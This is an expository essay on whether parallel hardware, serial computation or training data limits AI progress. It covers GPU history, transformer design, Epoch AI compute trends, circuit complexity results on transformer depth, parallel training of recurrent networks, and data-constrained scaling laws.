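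In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on GPUs made for video games. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used one to train a plain network by ordinary backpropagation, and the network set a record for reading handwritten digits. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights to classify photographs. It did not fit into the 3 gigabytes of memory on one gaming GPU, so they put half of each layer on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, the network's top five labels did not include the correct one for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

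Hooker also compares two systems used to train a network to recognise cats. Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012, and a year later another group needed only two such cores and four GPUs. The later group's paper describes three machines with four GPUs each, but the reduction is still very large. Both systems were highly parallel, so the comparison shows the benefit of suitable hardware more than the benefit of parallelism.

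Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes an idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. This supports the view that hardware determines how fast AI advances, since a good idea made little progress for decades without the right machine. But it is a problem for Sutton's version of that view. If researchers kept the methods that ran well on GPUs and dropped the others, the success of those methods doesn't show that massive parallel arithmetic is the only route to better AI. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on AI chips. Nobody knows how well they would have done on hardware designed for them, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. Developing a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million,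 so few people would have paid to test the idea.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It suggests that chips optimised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. The example is slightly odd, because refining many tokens at once gives a GPU plenty of parallel work.

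### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, a list of numbers called its state. It computes the state after the 500th token from the state after the 499th, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 steps in order, even during training, when the whole text is available from the start. A GPU can process many texts at once, but each takes up memory, and processing more of them doesn't reduce the number of steps each one requires.

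In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which has no such state. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information to every token directly from the tokens before it. During training, the chip computes attention for all 1,000 positions at once, hiding later tokens from earlier ones so that the model learns to predict each next token without seeing it. The chain of dependent steps grows with the number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and hardly at all with the length of the text. The researchers trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

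Standard attention needs more operations than recurrence but a much shorter chain of dependent steps. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each attention layer processes about 500,000 pairs of tokens, while a recurrent network makes 1,000 updates. Pointer jumping makes the same tradeoff, which is worthwhile only on a machine that can do the extra operations simultaneously. The transformer would have been much less attractive on a single slow processor.

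The transformer also had advantages unrelated to parallel hardware. Attention gives a token direct access to a word hundreds of places earlier, while a recurrent network has to carry that information through its state. Researchers have also measured a large gain in performance from the transformer for the same training compute. Some newer recurrent designs can process tokens in parallel too, because they use only linear updates, such as multiplying the state by a number and adding the new input. A chip can combine these updates in a tree, which takes about 10 to 20 rounds for 1,000 tokens. Older recurrent networks couldn't use this method because they applied a non-linear function at every step. Transformers still work serially when they generate text, writing one token after another.

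### What drove the growth in training compute

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI has also broken down the growth for leading models since 2018 into factors that multiply together, and it compares their logarithms to find each one's share.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
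|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6, while the direct estimate for training compute is 4.2. Epoch AI attributes the gap to not having all three figures for every model. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips mattered more, accounting for about 48% of the growth.

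Most of the gain from faster chips is parallelism too. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 (2022) cost six times as much as its P100 (2016) and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, making it about 100 times as powerful. Its clock is only about a third faster. The rest of the gain came from more arithmetic units, circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, and shorter numbers, which let a chip process more of them at once. Overall, roughly two-thirds of the growth in training compute came from doing more computation at once and one-third from longer training runs.

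Growth from longer training runs may soon end. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimates that runs will reach the longest sensible duration, about nine months, around 2027. To keep training compute growing 4.2-fold a year after that, with chips improving at the old rate, companies would have to triple the number of chips per run every year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, including gains from better chips. To sustain 4.2-fold growth at that rate, companies would have to devote a larger share of a site to one run or spread the run over several sites.

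These figures show how fast compute has grown, but not that it caused the progress. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Its estimate of training compute shows no comparable jump. Someone who thinks hardware is the limit could reply that reasoning models use many more chips when they answer questions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) still calls compute scaling the key physical trend behind frontier progress, but warns that its data on closed models are thin after early 2025.

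### Money, power and memory

One objection is that AI companies are short of computation rather than parallel hardware in particular. If a manufacturer offered a single processor as fast as 100,000 H100s, at the same price and power consumption, any AI company would gladly take it, and its engineers would have much less to do. Parallel hardware matters because nobody can build such a processor.

Money is one candidate for the real limit. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. The technology news site The Information called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of cloud-company executives. It cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion.

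Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion in debt for it. Google and the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed much of this debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. But in the longer term, once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would require the industry's investment to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

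Electricity is another limit. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the United States is short of grid connections more than of energy. The median wait to connect a power plant has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. So far, limited power has probably delayed particular sites more than it has held back total capacity.

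Memory is the most serious rival to parallel hardware as the limit, because the shortage is inside the chip package. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the logic, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. They could have outbid phone and laptop makers for more logic dies, but there was hardly any more memory to buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025 and memory after that, with the memory shortage expected to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

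So in 2025 the arithmetic units were not the scarcest part of a parallel computer. This doesn't rule out parallel hardware as the limit, because a chip that can't fetch its data quickly leaves most of those units idle, and memory makes up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost. Epoch AI expects logic, which includes the arithmetic units, to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, as Nvidia's next chips move to a newer manufacturing process and AI takes a larger share of the most advanced production lines.

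## The view that serial steps are the limit

Extra chips cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many problems AI developers care about, including mathematical reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems, contain long chains of this kind. They conclude that more parallel computation will not be enough for these problems and that models will also have to take more steps in sequence.

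They introduce the idea with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks from the printed digits alone. In a hard one, the blanks depend on each other. Suppose ten easy puzzles have five independent blanks each, and one hard puzzle has 50 blanks that the solver can only work out one after another. Both jobs take 50 entries. Fifty people could finish the easy puzzles in the time it takes to make one entry, but on the hard puzzle 49 of them would always be waiting. Researchers usually report a model's computation as the total number of operations, which hides this difference.

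Real Sudoku doesn't fit the comparison perfectly, because solvers of hard puzzles often guess a digit and look for a contradiction, and different people can test different guesses at the same time. Liu and colleagues call the example a parable and base the exact claim on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

### Circuits, depth and the class TC

Complexity theorists often study parallel computation with circuits made of simple gates. Each gate takes bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. Threshold circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. All gates except NOT gates can have any number of inputs.

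The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which corresponds to work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to serial depth, because gates that don't depend on each other can operate at the same time. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and study how size and depth grow with n. They also require that a simple program can write out every circuit in the family, so that nobody can hide the hard part of a problem in the circuit design.

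In the classes below, the size or running time may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | Limit | Depth for n = 1,000,000, up to a constant factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Constant depth | Same as for n = 10 | Adding n numbers |
| TC¹ | Depth proportional to log n | 20 | Checking whether a network links two points |
| TC | Depth proportional to some fixed power of log n | 20, 400, 8,000 and so on | Everything in TC⁰ and TC¹ |
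| P | Polynomial time on one processor | Can be a million or more | Evaluating any given circuit |

Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, but threshold circuits can do it in constant depth because a single gate can count all its inputs at once. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. Many other papers call the same class NC.

### The circuit value problem and its relatives

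The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that seems inherently serial. The input is a description of a circuit and its input bits, and the task is to find the output. Suppose the bits a, b and c are 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 computes a AND b, which is 0. Gate 2 inverts that result and outputs 1. Gate 3 computes gate 2 AND c, which is 1. One processor can evaluate n gates this way in roughly n steps, so the problem is in P. Many processors can evaluate a wide, shallow circuit much faster, one level at a time. But a general method also has to handle long, narrow circuits, and nobody knows how to do that in polylogarithmic depth, meaning a fixed power of log n.

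A computer can translate any problem in P into a circuit value problem, essentially by writing out each step of a program as gates, and this translation is easy to do in parallel. A shallow method for the circuit value problem would therefore give a shallow method for every problem in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete.

Some P-complete problems look simple. One is predicting the cells of Rule 110, a cellular automaton made of a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at once. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. To find the value of one cell after 1,000 rounds, the obvious method makes a million updates. Processors can share the updates within a round, but they must go through the rounds in order. Predicting the positions of colliding balls is similar, because physicists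 have shown that suitably placed billiard balls can carry out any computation.

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that answering mathematical questions is also inherently serial. They note that a school word problem forms a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, much like a circuit that does arithmetic. This is weaker evidence, because problems in GSM8K, the set of school questions they discuss, take two to eight steps, and a model with dozens of layers has room for that many. The resemblance suggests only that much longer problems of the same kind could need many more steps.

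### An assumption that is still unproved

If TC and P were the same class, no problem in P would be inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume the classes differ, but acknowledge that this assumption is "widely-held but unproven".

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not TC versus P. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October included a proof that random choices do not help programs with very little memory. *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists it among the most important results. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which implies that certain polynomials need a very large number of additions and multiplications. This proof concerns the amount of arithmetic rather than its depth, which is the subject of TC versus P. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog,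 the theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, which suggests that no one had yet separated TC from P.

The more famous P versus NP question was also open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Answering it would not by itself settle whether TC equals P.

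### Why one pass through a transformer is shallow

A transformer produces each token with one forward pass through its layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Each layer adds, multiplies, divides and compares numbers, and attention sums contributions from up to n tokens, where n is the input length. Threshold circuits can do each of these operations in constant depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth doesn't grow with n either. A 96-layer model, for example, uses 96 layers whether a question has ten words or 100,000.

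The proof assumes that the model stores each number in roughly log n bits, but rounding to so few bits does not cause the limitation. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that transformers stay in TC⁰ even if the number of bits grows as a polynomial in n.

Theorists also believe, but haven't proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. If they are right, no model, however large, can solve every system of linear equations in a single pass. Chiang gives a simpler example, the formula (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check in one pass whether the brackets in such a formula match, but it can't correctly evaluate every formula of this kind.

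Developers adopted the transformer partly because chips can process all its tokens at once during training, but the same property keeps each pass shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff. They speculate that any architecture as easy to parallelise will have similar limits. They also mention that the restriction might help a model learn by narrowing the range of possible solutions, but they have no evidence.

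### How chain of thought and recurrence add depth

The limit no longer applies when a transformer writes intermediate text, because each new pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. Liu and colleagues compare training and generation for a model with 96 layers. During training, the model processes a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps, one per layer. Generating that many tokens takes 96 steps per token, or more than three million in total.

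A transformer can solve any problem in P if the length of its chain of thought can grow polynomially in n. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a chain of only about log n tokens is too short to help, because the transformer remains in TC⁰. The theorems therefore limit what a transformer can answer immediately, but today's reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens first. These models can compute serially, but doing so takes time. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes nearly three hours, and running more chains in parallel does not shorten it.

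Recurrent networks can also do long serial computations. Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and the network has to give their final order. The network's state can store the current order, one of 120 possibilities, and update after each shuffle. A transformer can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but this takes about log₂ n rounds, so a fixed number of layers is too few when n is large.

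State-space models such as Mamba look recurrent but update their state linearly, which makes them quick to train but less powerful. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that shallow circuits can simulate linear recurrent networks, whereas nonlinear recurrent networks can solve P-complete problems given enough numerical precision. In an experiment on determining whether a graph is connected, only the nonlinear networks did well.

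### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, widely used to generate images and video, start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. Each step works on the result of the last, but Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the steps add only a constant amount of serial depth. Any problem that a diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network can solve with high probability, even with unlimited steps, is itself in TC⁰.

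The proof uses an earlier bound on a diffusion model's error after T steps. One part of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in which correct outputs can vary. Another part comes from imperfect training and grows very slowly with T. If d stays the same as the problems get larger, and the training error is small enough, then some fixed T gives the right answer more than half the time at every problem size. Because T is fixed, running a constant-depth network T times is still a constant-depth computation.

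The result is still random, so the proof uses many parallel copies with different random numbers and takes a majority vote. With enough copies, at least one fixed choice of random numbers gives the right answer for all inputs of a given length. Finding that choice might take exponential time, so the theorem uses a looser version of TC⁰ in which the circuits only have to exist.

The theorem does not cover a network that is poorly trained or trained for a different purpose. It also doesn't cover outputs that vary in more dimensions as problems grow, as those of a text diffusion model writing out a long solution may well do. Liu and colleagues point out that image quality levels off at about 300 steps, and that some language models score about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. Both observations fit the theorem, but those tests may not need much serial computation.

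### Worst cases and approximate answers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the hardest instances of each problem. A parallel method may handle most instances that arise in practice, and may give approximate answers that are good enough. Finding the pressure of a gas, for example, does not require following every molecular collision, even though predicting each molecule's exact position may be inherently serial.

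The definitions also describe how the number of steps grows with input size, so they can mislead at practical sizes. For n = 1,000,000, the fifth power of log₂ n is about three million, so a "parallel" problem with that depth would take more sequential steps than a "serial" one that takes n.

But approximation does not always help. Liu and colleagues construct a game in which an agent sees a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates and a chain of gates that all output 1. The agent chooses gates from either the circuit or the chain. The reward is the depth of the deepest chosen gate if all the chosen gates output 1, and zero otherwise. To choose well, the agent has to estimate the depth of the deepest gate in the circuit that outputs 1. Theorists proved in the 1980s that estimating this depth to within any constant factor is P-complete.

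A good parallel player would make it easy to estimate the circuit's depth. It could compare the circuit with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gates, all at the same time. If it chose the circuit over the chain of 8 but not over the chain of 16, the depth would be roughly between 8 and 16. So unless TC equals P, every parallel player does arbitrarily badly, compared with the best possible play, in some version of the game.

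The game was built only for the proof, and nobody knows how often practical tasks resemble it. Liu and colleagues also mention ways around the result. A developer may be able to tolerate rare failures, or slow, serial training may find a good strategy that a shallow network can then carry out quickly.

Their experimental evidence is mixed. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units. This supports the view that width can't always replace depth, although the difference is only four layers. They also cite the board game Hex, which programs play better when they search more positions before each move. Hex is a poor test of serial computation, because different chips can search different branches of the tree. For mathematics, they rely on comparisons between long chains of thought and majority votes over shorter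 ones.

### How far a little extra depth goes

A looped transformer repeats some of its layers, so it can use more steps on longer inputs without more parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that about log₂ n repetitions, where n is the input length, are enough to solve two problems that are probably outside TC⁰.

One such problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The model first marks every pair of directly linked points as connected. In each later round, it marks points i and j as connected if some third point k is connected to both. Each round doubles the length of the paths it can detect, as in pointer jumping, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points.

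An ordinary transformer with enough layers can do the same. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 32 layers are enough for networks of 128 points, and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. However, their construction adds n³ blank tokens to hold intermediate results, where n is the number of points. This comes to about two million tokens for 128 points and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so in the larger case the number of tokens would be a much bigger obstacle than depth.

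The other problem is to recognise a regular language, which includes tasks like following the cups. Here 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. That allows 64 shuffles with 32 layers and about 260,000 with 80. (Merrill and Sabharwal's own figures, 107 and 440,000, leave out the rounding.)

They also trained transformers on a task of this kind, using 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and measured the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate. Adding about five layers doubled that length, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. According to their fitted curves, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 can follow about 310 rearrangements, and a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match it. That is far beyond the largest width they tested, 1,024, but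 it shows how poorly width substitutes for depth on this task.

The same results suggest that many useful tasks need only modest depth. Both problems are in TC, so Liu and colleagues would not call them inherently serial. For P-complete problems, a logarithmic number of repetitions is not enough unless TC equals P. These results fit experiments on networks of points. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which leading language models were almost perfect on small networks, and others in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the networks grew.

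### Training recurrent networks in parallel

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trains nonlinear recurrent networks without processing the tokens in order. It starts with guesses for all the states at once and then corrects them with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated linear approximation.

Suppose the state starts at 1, and each new state is the square of the last, divided by 10, plus 1. The next three states are 1.1, 1.121 and 1.1256641. A parallel method can start by guessing 1 for all three, then correct the guesses together. Near 1, a small change in one state changes the next by about a fifth as much. The first correction uses this linear approximation and gives 1.1, 1.12 and 1.124. The second updates the approximation and gives 1.1, 1.121 and 1.1256640. Because each correction is linear, chips can compute it for the whole sequence with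 a tree. For 512 tokens, three corrections take about 27 rounds instead of 512 steps, although each round involves more work.

Three corrections were enough for every network Danieli and colleagues used, and the method ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple sequential version. They trained networks with about 7 billion parameters and compared them by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The two recurrent networks scored 9.16 and 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer of similar size and 8.62 for the linear model Mamba2.

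In a separate test with single-layer models, the recurrent networks always determined correctly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, while the transformer and Mamba2 did little better than chance. This task is in TC⁰, so it doesn't require a long serial computation, and the two models may have failed because of their small size or their training. Mamba2 failed the test but had the best perplexity, which suggests that predicting ordinary text requires little of whatever extra power the nonlinear networks have.

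Danieli and colleagues had to simplify their networks to keep the corrections from taking too much computation. Within a recurrent layer, each part of the state is updated separately from the others, and only later layers mix them. They also warn that three corrections may not be enough for other designs. In the worst case, the method needs as many corrections as there are tokens, which makes it slower than the sequential version.

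*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) explains when the method works. If small disturbances die out, as in the example above, the method needs at most about (log T)² rounds for a sequence of T steps, or roughly 400 for a million steps. In a chaotic system, small disturbances grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a thousand trillion doubles at every step, it becomes as large as the state itself after about 50 steps. A guess can then follow the update rule almost perfectly at every step and still be wrong by the end, so the method has little to guide its corrections.

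*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a dissertation on these methods, disputes the common description of recurrent networks as "inherently sequential". The description is wrong for many trained networks, but this doesn't remove the parallelism tradeoff. If a few corrections are always enough, the network's computation is shallow, and it cannot solve inherently serial problems unless TC equals P. Training recurrent networks in parallel is faster, but it doesn't remove the serial steps that long serial computations need.

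### Faster steps and the risk of serial training

Liu and colleagues ask hardware designers for processors with high clock rates that spend less time moving data. Their example is Cerebras's CS-3 system, which uses a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer and so has very fast on-chip memory. Since heat has kept clock rates almost flat for two decades, most of the improvement will probably have to come from moving data faster. A wafer-sized chip also has hundreds of thousands of cores, so they are in effect asking for parallel hardware with lower latency.

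In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers whether training could also become much more serial. Researchers might find a better optimiser that is hard to spread over many chips, or return to recurrent networks that have no parallel training method. They might also find ways to choose or create the most useful training examples, so that a few examples per update teach a model more than thousands of random ones. A few dozen or a few hundred GPUs might then be enough for the main training run, and adding the rest of a huge cluster would slow it down.

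If training shifted to serial steps, the company with the fastest chip for a single step would have an enormous lead. Gwern imagines a training run that takes half a year on a chip that completes an update in 1 millisecond. A competitor whose chips need 50 milliseconds would take 25 years. Work such as *ParaRNN* makes one route to serial training less likely, because it gives at least some nonlinear recurrent networks a parallel training method. Gwern puts the probability of the shift below 25%, but argues that a company spending more than $100 billion on GPU clusters should be willing to spend over $100 million on fast serial chips as insurance.

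## The view that algorithms and data are the limit

Some researchers think that more or faster chips alone will not produce much more capable AI. They think companies with huge clusters need more text to train on and methods that learn more from it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) write, "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck."

The best-known holder of this view is Ilya Sutskever, who helped train the 2012 image network on two gaming GPUs, became OpenAI's chief scientist and later co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He explained it in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, and that companies then spent 2020 to 2025 mostly scaling up one recipe, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the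 next token in a vast body of text. Investing in pretraining was low-risk because more data and compute reliably gave a better model. But the data is "very clearly finite", and Sutskever doubts that 100 times the scale would transform everything, so he concluded that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Sutskever accepts that much more compute helps a company build the best system. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

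Sutskever also argued that good ideas don't need the largest clusters. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he said equal about two of today's. Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at ever larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also cited estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies split their research compute among many projects. His examples show that a small experiment can reveal a good idea, but picking the best of 50 ideas for a frontier model may take many large experiments.

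### Why larger models need more text

Researchers judge pretraining by a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described it with a formula known by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E reflects the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, but the third shrinks only with more training text.

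*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the constants to models with 14 to 600 million parameters. By this fit, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens has a loss of 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.68 = 2.70. Even an infinitely large model trained once on the same text would have a loss of 2.03. Making both the model and the text ten times larger, which takes 100 times the compute, lowers the loss to about 1.95.

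Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a given amount of compute. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens requires C = 6ND operations. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6).

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
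| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |

A hundred times the compute therefore requires ten times the text. In the table, all the compute goes into pretraining. Real models may need less text because companies also use compute for reinforcement learning. They may instead need more because developers often choose smaller models, which are cheaper to run, and train them for longer.

### How much text there is

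Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put on the public web. In the 2024 revision, they assume that Google indexes about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Their median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think only 10 to 40% of this is good enough for training, but that training on that part repeatedly can make it worth three to five times as much. These adjustments roughly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

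The larger model in the table would need about this much. Villalobos and colleagues expect that a training run will probably use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, this would happen about a year sooner. These dates are uncertain, and in 2022 Epoch AI forecast that the stock would run out in 2024.

People won't write new text fast enough to meet the demand for training data. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock of web text grows by 0 to 10% a year, whereas fourfold annual growth in compute doubles the amount of text needed each year. They also calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens,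 but using them would raise serious privacy and legal problems and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

Images, video and audio may help more. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that with these included, developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much a model can learn about language or reasoning from video.

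### What repeated text is worth

Developers can also train on the same text several times. If a model that reads a billion tokens twice ends up as good as one that reads 1.9 billion different tokens once, each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a new one. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this value for models with 23 to 361 million parameters and found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for those trained on 300.

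A model trained too many times on the same text overfits, meaning it starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Chai and Xiong estimate from fitted curves that a model trained on 500 million different tokens does best with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the data. Beyond that point, extra compute raises the loss, whether it goes into a larger model or more passes. Larger models also overfit after fewer passes. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

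An earlier study by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) was more optimistic. It found that training on the same text for up to about four passes did almost no harm, and that useful gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at 40, as summarized in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Qin and colleagues extrapolate that four passes is right only for models with around 3 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained for fewer. They also find that repeated text loses value faster when a model has more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong find the opposite, and their result seems more reliable on this point because they compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on new text instead of inferring the value from a fitted formula.

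### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get if text were fixed and compute unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard method, too many passes over the text or too many parameters raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each.

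They then strengthened weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly toward zero at each update. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one, and with this change larger models kept improving. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble can do better than a single model because each member tends to learn somewhat different patterns.

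The table compares the methods by data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Best measured data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 (one model) |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 (five models) |

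The estimates of 3.43 and 3.17 extrapolate to infinitely large models and, for ensembles, infinitely many members. In the last column, each model has 1.4 billion parameters.

Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, but developers can transfer most of the benefit to a single model. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million parameters partly on text written by an ensemble of eight such models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also further trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

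Researchers have since found other ways to delay overfitting. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. The model stopped improving after 8 passes through the data with large batches and after 20 with smaller ones. When Min also combined the documents differently in each pass and changed how the model stores its vocabulary, it kept improving for 32 passes. A 153-million-parameter model went from 40 useful passes to 240. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) borrowed random masking from diffusion models and estimate that it helps as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text. Lovelace and colleagues report that strong weight decay reduces overfitting by about 70%.

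These experiments support Sutskever in one respect, because with any given method, compute eventually stops helping. Min maps the point beyond which neither more GPUs nor more time lowers the loss, and only new methods moved it.

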